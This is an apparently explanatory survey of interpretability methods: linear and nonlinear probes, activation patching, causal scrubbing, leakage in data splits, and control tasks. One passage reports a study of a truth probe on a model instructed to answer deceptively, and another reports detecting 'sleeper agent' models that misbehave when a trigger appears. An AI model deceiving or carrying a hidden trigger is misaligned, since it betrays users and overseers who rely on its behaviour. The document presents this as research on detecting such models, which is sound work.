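# Nonlinear probes, nearest-neighbour probes and causal scrubbing: testing whether a neural network holds a concept and uses it

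## What it means for a concept to be present in a network, and to be used

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. Many of its results say that a network represents some concept, such as whether a statement is true in a language model, or how many objects are in a picture in an image model. The evidence for such a result is usually of two kinds. In the older kind, researchers train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the network's internal numbers. In the other, called an intervention, they replace some of those numbers with ones the network computed on a different input and see whether the output changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the popularity of probing to the late 2010s, when large pretrained language models performed very well and nobody could say why.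 Interventions became popular around 2020, probably in part because few probing studies had tested their claims causally.

Both kinds of evidence have gaps, and three further tests are meant to close some of them. A nonlinear probe can detect a concept that the usual linear probe misses. A nearest-neighbour probe labels an internal state using the labels of the most similar known states. Causal scrubbing starts from a full hypothesis about how the network does a task, then makes, all at once, every replacement of internal numbers that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right. What these tests can establish depends on the meaning of "represents", which people use for several different claims.

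### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image), turns each token into a vector, and revises these vectors in a series of steps called layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes for a given input at a given layer and position. It has 768 coordinates in a small model and several thousand in large ones.

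Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this (leaving out a normalisation step) as

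$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the total once attention has added its share. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer put into the stream stays there unless a later layer happens to cancel it. So a concept can sit in the activations long after the network has finished with it, or without the network ever having had a use for it. That is a large part of why presence and use come apart.

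### The linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation $h$ by a weighted sum of its coordinates:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

The probe learns the weights $W$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ turns the raw scores into a prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results, and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold.

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network without altering it and stores the activation at one chosen layer and position. The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on part of this data and keeps the rest for scoring, a split that *Conditional probing* (2021) builds into its formal definition of the method. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probed an image model for the number of shapes in a picture, using 1,000 images with counts from one to ten and keeping a quarter of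 them for testing. That left 750 images for training, while each activation has 768 coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, a linear rule can generally fit any labels, so only the score on the unseen images is informative (guessing would get 10%). Even that score needs to be compared with how well the probe can learn randomly assigned labels, which researchers call a control task.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, the activation's extent along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. A weighted sum of activations would then be enough to detect the concept, which is not obvious given how nonlinear these networks are. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version only some. Barez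 and colleagues find good support for the weak version in the success of linear probes and in experiments that steer a model by adding a single direction. They also list enough counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture forces linear structure. Attention heads and the final output layer read the residual stream through a matrix multiplication, so whatever they read must lie along directions that do not change with context. The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only features that are defined as recoverable by a linear map. A later MLP can combine coordinates in ways the theorem does not cover.

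### Activation patching

The second kind of evidence comes from changing the network's activations while it runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with an example of factual recall, asking how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves, say, the output of the MLP in one layer. Then comes a run on "The Colosseum is in", in which the saved Louvre output overwrites the Colosseum one at that single place, and everything after it proceeds as normal. If the score for "Paris" goes up and the score for "Rome" goes down, that MLP output carries something about the landmark that affects the answer. Repeating the swap layer by layer gives a map of where this happens. In symbols, the effect of replacing the activations of some components $S$ on input $x$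 is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde{h}_S$ the activations from the other run, and $M$ some measure of the output, such as the gap between the scores for "Rome" and "Paris".

A swap only tests what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are in English and concern where a landmark is, so swapping components that handle the language or the type of question will have no effect. If the source prompt had been the Italian for "The Colosseum is in", the same procedure would have located the components that handle the language instead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of output measure and how the input is altered can also change the conclusions.

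The direction of patching also matters. Patching an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the normal run into an altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If the network needs two signals together, restoring only one has no effect, even though corrupting either one damages the behaviour. If either signal is enough on its own, corrupting only one has no effect.

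The second situation occurs in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found three attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that copy the right name to the output. When they knocked out all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Anyone who saw only that result would have concluded that the three heads did not matter.

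### Four claims

"The network represents X" can mean any of the following, from the least demanding to the most:

- some rule can read X off the activation;
- a linear rule can read X off the activation;
- changing the activation changes the output;
- the activation does the particular job that the hypothesis assigns to it.

Claims that a concept can be read from a network's activations, by any rule, are about presence, while claims about how changing an activation affects the output, or what job the activation does, are about use. These claims are ordered by how much a researcher commits to in making them. A later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones, since an activation can affect the output even where a linear probe does badly on it.

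A network can store a concept in a form that a nonlinear probe can read but a linear probe mostly cannot. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 possible answers, using a small MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. From the final activations, the MLP got about 95% of unseen problems right, while a linear probe got about 20%. Guessing would get about 1%, so the linear probe found some of the information but missed most of what the MLP could read. In other training runs, the same kind of network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well. So two networks that do the same task can store a concept in different forms.

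A linear rule can also read a concept from an activation that no longer affects the output. In the final layers of Huang and Chang's counting model, the tokens that cover an object give the total count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them between pictures with different counts doesn't change the answer. A standard vision transformer takes its answer from one summary token, and by the last layers the object tokens have little or no chance left to influence that token. This can't be seen from the probe's score. By contrast, the summary token passes 90% in the middle layers, but swapping it changes the answer only at the end.

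In the same experiments, a linear probe recovers the count only poorly from object tokens in the middle layers. But when Huang and Chang replaced an object's token in a one-object picture with the same object's token from a two-object picture, the model answered "two". They saw this pattern across 20 pairs of pictures. Their preliminary explanation is that attention is still gathering a rough signal from these tokens at that stage. A low linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use an activation.

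Even when a probe's direction influences a model's behaviour, much of what the probe relies on may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into about 16,000 candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features best aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they picked the features on one half of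 the data and tested them on the other, the difference was smaller but still present, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

For some purposes, such as detection, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the concept. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. That is enough to build an alarm, but it explains little about how the model decides to misbehave.

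The last gap, between having an effect and doing a specific job, is the easiest to overlook because a successful swap already feels like proof. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model has to detect that "John" appears twice. Wang and colleagues found four heads that are active at the second "John" and affect the answer. To test whether these heads pass on the repeated name or its position, they patched in the heads' outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different position did at least 88% of the damage caused by patching the next heads along the path. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position did less than 8%. So the heads pass on the position of the first "John" and hardly anything about the name itself. A single swap that changed both the name and the position would have shown a large effect, but it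 would not have ruled out that the heads pass on the name.

A swap can even produce an effect that the network does not normally have. Researchers often replace only one direction within an activation, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this can activate a pathway that is normally inactive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites one such case, on the Mary-and-John task. Patching a single direction in an MLP's output cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole output, including that direction, gave −8% on the same scale, a slight increase in the preference. Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute how serious this problem is, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. Still, such an effect is weak evidence that the network normally uses that direction for the task.

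Philosophers have made similar distinctions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for calling a pattern of activations a representation. Roughly, the pattern must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar versions of the first two criteria but drops the third. On either view, a good probe score is not enough to call a pattern a representation.

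### Two senses of "stronger"

Nonlinear probes and causal scrubbing both count as stronger than the methods they extend, but in nearly opposite ways.

A researcher who uses a flexible probe assumes less about how the network stores the concept. If a linear probe fails, the network may lack the concept or may store it in a curved or scattered arrangement. If a well-trained nonlinear probe also fails, with plenty of data, the concept is much more likely to be absent. But success with a flexible probe is weaker evidence that the network holds the concept, since the probe may be computing the concept rather than reading it from the network.

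*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations hold exactly as much information about, say, a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. Processing an input cannot add information about it, and the assumption ensures that the model's processing does not lose any. The paper concludes that one should always use the best probe available. One could also conclude that if there is no limit on the rule used to read the activations, nearly everything in the input can be read from them, so finding a concept there tells us little about the network. To be informative, a claim that a concept is present needs a stated class of probes and a control for what those probes can learn on their own.

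Nonlinear probes and nearest-neighbour probes both test whether some rule can read a concept from a network's activations. Nearest-neighbour probes also assume that activations with the same label lie close together. Comparing either kind with a linear probe can also suggest whether a linear rule misses something. Neither kind provides evidence that the network uses the concept.

Causal scrubbing tests whether a component does a particular job, and it is a stronger test than an ordinary patch because it checks more of the hypothesis at once. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced the method, gives a toy example with three numbers as input. Suppose the hypothesis is that unit A checks whether the first number is above 3, unit B does the same for the second, unit D combines the two, and unit C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation should be interchangeable with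 its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. B's can come from any other input whose second number is above 3, and C's from any input (a resampling ablation). Causal scrubbing makes such replacements together and checks whether the network still does its task as well as before. An ordinary patch on A might show that A affects the output, but not that its effect depends only on whether the first number is above 3.

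A hypothesis that passes has therefore survived many chances to fail, but Redwood Research concede that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, since it checks only whether a unit treats inputs alike when they are equivalent under the hypothesis. When performance collapses, the researcher learns that some part of the hypothesis is wrong, but not which part.

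## Training a nonlinear probe

A linear probe can fail on a concept that is clearly present in the activations. Suppose activations have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the inputs fall into four tight clusters of equal size near (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1). The concept is true when the two signs differ, a pattern known as exclusive-or (XOR). Anyone who saw the four clusters on a plot could label a new point correctly.

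A straight line does best by cutting off one corner, which gives 75% accuracy. For example, the rule "true if $x_1 - x_2$ is above 1" correctly classifies the true cluster at (+1, −1) and both false clusters, but misclassifies the true cluster at (−1, +1). No line can get all four clusters right, because the midpoint between the two true clusters is (0, 0), and so is the midpoint between the two false ones. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so (0, 0) would have to score both above and below the threshold.

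Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, doesn't reach 75% accuracy. When all its weights are zero, every point gets a probability of 0.5, and the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the sum of $(0.5 - y_i)\,x_i$ over the examples, where $y_i$ is 1 for true and 0 for false. The true and false examples have the same average position, so this sum is zero. The loss has only one minimum, so the weights stay at zero and every input gets the same score. This gives an AUC of 0.5. (The AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a random true example scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting as half.) The corner-cutting rule also has an AUC of 0.5, despite its 75% accuracy, because it gives the two true clusters scores of +2 and −2 and both false clusters a score of 0.

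If we add the product $x_1x_2$ as a feature, thresholding it at zero separates the classes perfectly, because the product is −1 when the signs differ and +1 when they match. Nonlinear probes succeed by building features like this, and families of probes differ mainly in which features they build easily.

### What each kind of probe can read

The most common choice is a small MLP. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the versions with one and two hidden layers as

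$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h)) \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_3\, g(W_2\, g(W_1 h)))$$

where $g$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Each hidden unit measures how far the activation extends along one direction, and ignores it below a threshold. Two units are enough for the example. One computes $g(x_1 - x_2)$, the other $g(x_2 - x_1)$, and their sum is 2 when the signs differ and 0 when they match. With enough units, an MLP can approximate practically any boundary. That makes it a good default, but a high score doesn't reveal what sort of structure the MLP found.

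A quadratic probe is easier to inspect. It adds to the linear score a weighted sum of products of coordinates, $h^\top W h$. An activation with 768 coordinates has about 295,000 distinct products, which is too many to weight separately with ordinary amounts of data. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, therefore build the quadratic part from 64 squared projections:

$$s = w_0 + w^\top h + \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_r\,(u_r^\top h)^2$$

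A single squared term is enough for the example, since $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ is 4 when the signs differ and 0 when they match. Their probes, which they built to detect harmful prompts, use powers up to the fifth. They fit the linear part first, freeze it, and then train each higher power on top of the ones before. The nonlinear probe therefore contains the linear one unchanged, and any difference in score comes from the added terms. They can also calculate how much each pair of coordinates contributed to a decision, but they concede that the contributions are spread over too many pairs for people to interpret easily.

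Fitting a separate Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) to each class also gives a quadratic boundary, but it works poorly with many coordinates. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) compared such a probe with a linear one on grammatical properties in six languages, using a score that reaches its maximum of 1 when the probe removes all uncertainty about the label. With 10 randomly chosen coordinates, the Gaussian probe scored −0.15 and the linear one −0.28. With all 768, the linear probe rose to 0.78 and the Gaussian probe fell to about −1,067. The Gaussian probe's accuracy held up much better, because an extremely confident wrong answer lowers accuracy no more than any other wrong answer.

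Kernel probes work by comparing activations. A kernel is a function $\kappa$ that measures how similar two activations are, and a kernel classifier scores a new activation by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The most popular kernel is the radial basis function, or RBF:

$$\kappa(h_i, h_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. In the example, a probe with a moderately small $\sigma$ gives each new point the label of its own cluster, much as a nearest-neighbour probe would.

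White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, used kernels to look for grammar. They started from Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which tries to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from a language model's activations. That probe learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance between $Bh_i$ and $Bh_j$ matches the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. White and colleagues kept $B$ at the same size but replaced the distance with one derived from the RBF kernel:

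$$d(h_i, h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\|Bh_i - Bh_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

On activations from multilingual BERT, an early Google language model, the RBF kernel raised the share of correctly recovered tree links in all six languages White and colleagues tried, by between 2.6 percentage points (Basque) and 8.4 (Tamil). A polynomial kernel raised it only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel lowered it in all six, so nonlinearity alone does not explain the improvement. They suggest that the RBF kernel does well because attention computes something similar.

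White and colleagues also measured how well the predicted distances ranked all pairs of words, and on this measure the RBF probe did worse than the linear one in English, Finnish and Korean. The RBF distance levels off at $\sqrt{2}$, so it barely distinguishes words that are far apart. The comparison is also imperfect because two probes with the same number of parameters aren't necessarily equally flexible, and the paper treats parameter count only as a proxy for complexity.

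Boosted trees apply yes-or-no tests to single coordinates, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that tests whether $x_1$ is positive and then whether $x_2$ is positive solves the example. Trees with one test each cannot solve it, however many are added, because their sum is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. Even when two tests are allowed, the first brings no improvement on its own, so an algorithm that requires a gain at every split may never add the second. Trees also need many small steps to approximate a concept that lies along a slanted direction. They are best suited to concepts that depend on a few individual coordinates.

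### Choosing the activations

A researcher has to decide which layer and token position to read. For a concept that belongs to a word, researchers often read the word's last token, as Li and Subramani (2025) did for 25 language models in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. In models that process text from left to right, this is the first position where the activations can depend on the whole word. For a concept that belongs to a whole prompt, Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens. Averaging is convenient but dilutes any signal present at only one position.

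Probe accuracy also depends on which part of the layer the activation comes from. When Li and Subramani probed for a word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*), accuracy in the middle layers was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream, but only 0.2 to 0.4 on the outputs of attention. A low score on attention outputs alone would have been weak evidence that the information was absent.

Researchers usually train both probes at every layer and pick one layer using validation data, which they keep separate from the training and test data. They should then compare the two probes at that layer. If each probe is tested at its own best layer, the difference between their results reflects the choice of layer as well as the choice of probe.

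Simple formatting mistakes can spoil a probe's results. Some software adds a special start token when it formats a chat prompt, and a second processing pass can mistakenly add another. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe on a Mistral model scored an AUC of 0.534, no better than chance, when the start token was duplicated. Removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer.

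### Splitting the data

Datasets for probing often contain several rows from one source, such as several questions about one person or a true and a false version of one statement. If a researcher splits the rows into training and test sets at random, the probe's test results can depend on the source instead of the concept. Splitting by source avoids this by keeping all rows from one source in the same set.

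In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how the data split affects a probe that predicts whether a language model's answer about a scientist is correct. The probe's AUC was between 0.73 and 0.77 (the paper's text and table disagree) when no scientist appeared in both the training and test sets, and 0.90 when questions were split at random. A different detector, which removes keywords from the question and measures how the answer changes, gained only about 0.01 from the random split. Some of the probe's gain may come from a switch from cross-validation to a single held-out set, but most of it probably comes from sharing scientists between the training and test sets.

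A leak can also lower the score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, each example came in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in training and the other in the test, so the probe gave the test version the label of the training version, which was wrong. Accuracy was 0.244, well below chance, and rose to 0.56 when the split kept the versions together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports one leak that raised a score and another that lowered one. One probe scored 84.5% on test data that contained exact mirror images of its training rows. Another scored 21.75% after training on the oppositely labelled partners of 74% of its test items.

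Leakage is most obvious when the same activation vectors appear in both the training and test sets. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control in which a probe had to distinguish two models with no relevant differences. The probe reached an AUC close to 1.0 because of such duplicates.

When a researcher compares two probes, a leak gives a larger advantage to the one that relies more on memorising. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of software that sorts purchases into categories, removed duplicates from the test data and measured how far each classifier's score fell. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example lost 8.0 and 8.6 points on two datasets, while a fine-tuned transformer lost 4.1 and 3.4. An MLP can memorise more than a linear probe can, so a leak will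 tend to raise its score more, and the difference can be mistaken for evidence of nonlinear structure.

Not every dataset has this problem. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probed for errors in a model's reasoning, keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUC by at most 0.003. But it is easy to count the sources that appear on both sides, and there should be none.

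### Fitting the two probes

The linear probe comes first and needs as much care as the nonlinear one, because any accuracy it loses through bad tuning will look like evidence that the network stores the concept nonlinearly. A reasonable recipe is to rescale each coordinate by its mean and spread on the training data, train probes with a wide range of penalties on large weights until the loss stops falling, and choose the penalty using validation data.

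Rescaling is easy to skip but can matter a lot. Li and Subramani found activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Meta's Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40. They used a fixed penalty of 0.01 for their linear probes. On raw activations, a penalty that restrains a probe's weights for one of these models may have almost no effect for the other.

Both probes should get a similar amount of tuning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tried ten combinations of hyperparameters for each type of probe. Ten tries cover the single hyperparameter of its logistic regression thoroughly, but hardly cover the eight hyperparameters of its boosted trees. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used the same data split, learning rate, batch size and number of steps for its linear and MLP probes.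 It then reported each probe's best test accuracy during training, which amounts to using the test data to choose when to stop. This inflates both scores, possibly by different amounts.

Typical MLP probes are small. Li and Subramani used 64 hidden units, and *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, used two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Both stopped training once the validation score stopped improving. Even a small MLP has far more parameters than a linear probe. For a yes-or-no concept and 768 coordinates, a linear probe has 769 parameters and an MLP with 20 hidden units has 15,401.

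Widening a probe's hidden layer often improves accuracy very little. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 97.2%, while accuracy on a control task with random labels fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. The extra units mostly added capacity to memorise. Whether a second hidden layer helps depends on the task. It made no difference for parts of speech, but raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.9% when the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically.

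Hewitt and Liang found that penalising large weights could curb memorising by an MLP with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain an MLP, did not consistently curb memorising. Training on fewer sentences also curbed it on the part-of-speech task, but greatly reduced accuracy on the grammatical task.

### Reporting the gap

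The probe gap is the nonlinear probe's score minus the linear probe's score, on the same activations and test data. Both probes answer the same test items, so the informative items are those where only one of them is right. If the MLP alone is right on $n_M$ items and the linear probe alone on $n_L$, McNemar's test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_M - n_L)^2}{n_M + n_L}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Take 1,000 test items and a gap of two points. If the MLP alone is right on 60 and the linear probe alone on 40, the value is 4, just enough. If the numbers are 160 and 140, the gap is still two points but the value is only 1.3.

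Detecting a small difference between two probes can take a lot of data. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared logistic regression with a 20-unit MLP on whether someone had swapped two words in a sentence. The average absolute difference between the probes was 2.2 points with 64 test sentences and 1.3 points with 16,384. Even with the larger test set, the researchers could not reliably tell the two probes apart, though they could on some other tasks.

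McNemar's test assumes that the test items are independent, but several questions about the same scientist are not. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole questions, with all their answers, and scoring both arms of a comparison on the same resamples. The spread of the differences gives a confidence interval for the gap. Comparing separate intervals for each probe is less sensitive. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that an MLP beat logistic regression by 0.037 AUC on average, but that their intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 conditions. Two intervals can overlap even when one probe is consistently better, because both probes tend to do worse on the same items.

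The gap between an MLP and a linear probe can also depend on where the test data come from. When Oldfield and colleagues probed a Qwen model for harmful prompts, the MLP beat the linear probe by 1.8 points on a random slice of the training set. On the separate test set, which was harder for every probe, the linear probe was ahead by 0.05 points. Some of what the MLP had learned evidently didn't carry over to other prompts.

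Papers define "gap" differently, so readers should check the definition. Li and Subramani's gap is a difference in selectivity (accuracy minus accuracy on a control task) rather than in raw scores. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) computes its linear score by passing an activation straight through the model's own output layer, with no trained probe, and treats a large "probe gap" as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the gap would be just as large if the concept were encoded linearly along a direction that the output layer does not use.

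### When the gap misleads

An MLP can represent any rule that a linear probe can, so if it scores clearly lower, that is a sign that training went wrong, usually from overfitting. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed language models for the misconceptions behind students' mistakes. On a dataset with 565 examples, the MLP did worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the whole explanation, but the MLP's poor results on the smaller one don't rule out nonlinear structure. The kind of input also matters. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, logistic regression scored 0.359 on simple word-count vectors and the MLP only 0.218.

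A near-zero gap in accuracy between the two probes means little if both are close to the maximum. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, the probes scored 97.2% and 97.3%, which leaves hardly any room for a difference, whatever the activations are like. A harder version of the task or a smaller training set might produce a larger gap.

Results are more misleading when only one of the probes is at its ceiling. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* probed a forecasting model for properties of its input such as volatility. The MLP probe already had its maximum score at the model's first layer, which only multiplies each stretch of 16 raw values by a matrix. The model had not yet calculated volatility, so the MLP must have done so itself. The linear probe improved at later layers, once the model had put the information into linear form.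 The large early gap between the probes therefore came from the MLP's own calculation, and the MLP's score was already too high to rise when the model did that work.

A gap between a linear and a nonlinear probe may come from the choice of label rather than from how the network stores information. In the example with four clusters, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two separate facts that the network stores along two straight directions. If the label is whether their signs differ, the gap is as large as possible, with an AUC of 0.5 for the linear probe and 1.0 for a probe with the product $x_1x_2$. The gap disappears if the label is the sign of $x_1$, even though the activations are the same. The best-known real case is Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where linear probes did poorly on "black or white" but well on "mine or theirs". Colour follows the sign-difference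 pattern because it depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is.

Before calling a concept nonlinear, a researcher should try to identify the simpler facts that the nonlinear probe is combining and test whether a linear probe can decode each one. A quick check is to add a suspected product of these facts to the linear probe as one extra feature. If the linear probe then performs as well as the nonlinear one, the network may represent only the simpler facts, and the nonlinear probe may be combining them.

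## Checking that the probe has not learned the task by itself

When an MLP probe predicts a concept from an activation, the MLP may be computing some of the concept itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), a blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper, illustrates this with a camera. A network can be trained to classify a camera's photographs, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to classify images. The photographs contain enough information about the scene for the network to classify them. Activations also retain much of the input, and a flexible probe with plenty of labelled examples can compute the concept from that information. This happened in the time-series study described earlier, where the MLP computed volatility itself.

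### Do activations contain everything in the input?

The earlier argument that activations hold exactly as much information about a label as the input does comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the activations that a network computes from it, and $T$ a label such as a word's part of speech. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. The argument goes as follows.

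1. Probing estimates the mutual information $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$.
2. Computing on data cannot add information about a label (the data processing inequality), so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
3. No two sentences produce the same activations, so some function maps the activations back to the sentence. Applying that function is also computing on data, so $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$.
4. The two quantities are therefore equal. A perfect probe would measure how much sentences reveal about their grammar, and would tell us nothing about the network.

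Step 2 is a theorem, but it concerns true quantities that nobody can measure directly. A real probe $q$ gives only a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q$ is the probe's average loss in bits (its cross-entropy). Better probes tighten the bound, which is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best one available. Their own results show how loose it can be. They compared an MLP on multilingual BERT's activations with an MLP on fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. In theory, BERT's activations cannot hold less information than the fastText vectors. In six of eleven languages the estimate for part of speech came out lower anyway, by up to 0.13 bits in Turkish, although they had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They blame the limited training data.

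Later work supports step 3. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in language models that process text from left to right, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. This holds for randomly initialised models and after any finite amount of training. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activation. They also recovered 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, exactly from the activations of GPT-2 small.

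The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the theorem also treats activations as real numbers, while computers store them at finite precision. The recovery method uses the activations at every position, whereas a probe usually uses the activation at only one. Activations can also be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was only 0.001 apart, a difference that an ordinary probe would struggle to use.

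Recovering the text also takes a lot of computation. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, search for each token by repeatedly running the model and comparing activations. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer. Doubling the number of search steps and considering five times as many candidate tokens raised this to 97.5%, but took 27.5 seconds per token on a GPU. Nikolaou and colleagues' method is much faster, but it also needs the network's weights, which a probe does not have.

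Step 1 is therefore the premise to reject. *Conditional probing* describes a hypothetical representation that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary number. This representation has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations do, yet it is useless in practice. The paper concludes that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Pimentel and colleagues nearly agree, urging researchers to study "ease of extraction" instead, though they don't define it.

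A formula from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, helps to show what probes do measure. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz use the formula to defend this distinction, which Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy. But if steps 2 and 3 are right, $I(T;R)$ is the same at every layer, and even in an untrained network. Any difference in loss then comes from the last term, which reflects how hard the label was for this probe to learn. The controls below measure that difficulty in different ways.

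### Giving the probe random labels

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorise. Their control task for parts of speech gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common each tag is in the real data. A word keeps its tag in every sentence. No network can have learned these tags in advance, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on both tasks, and selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

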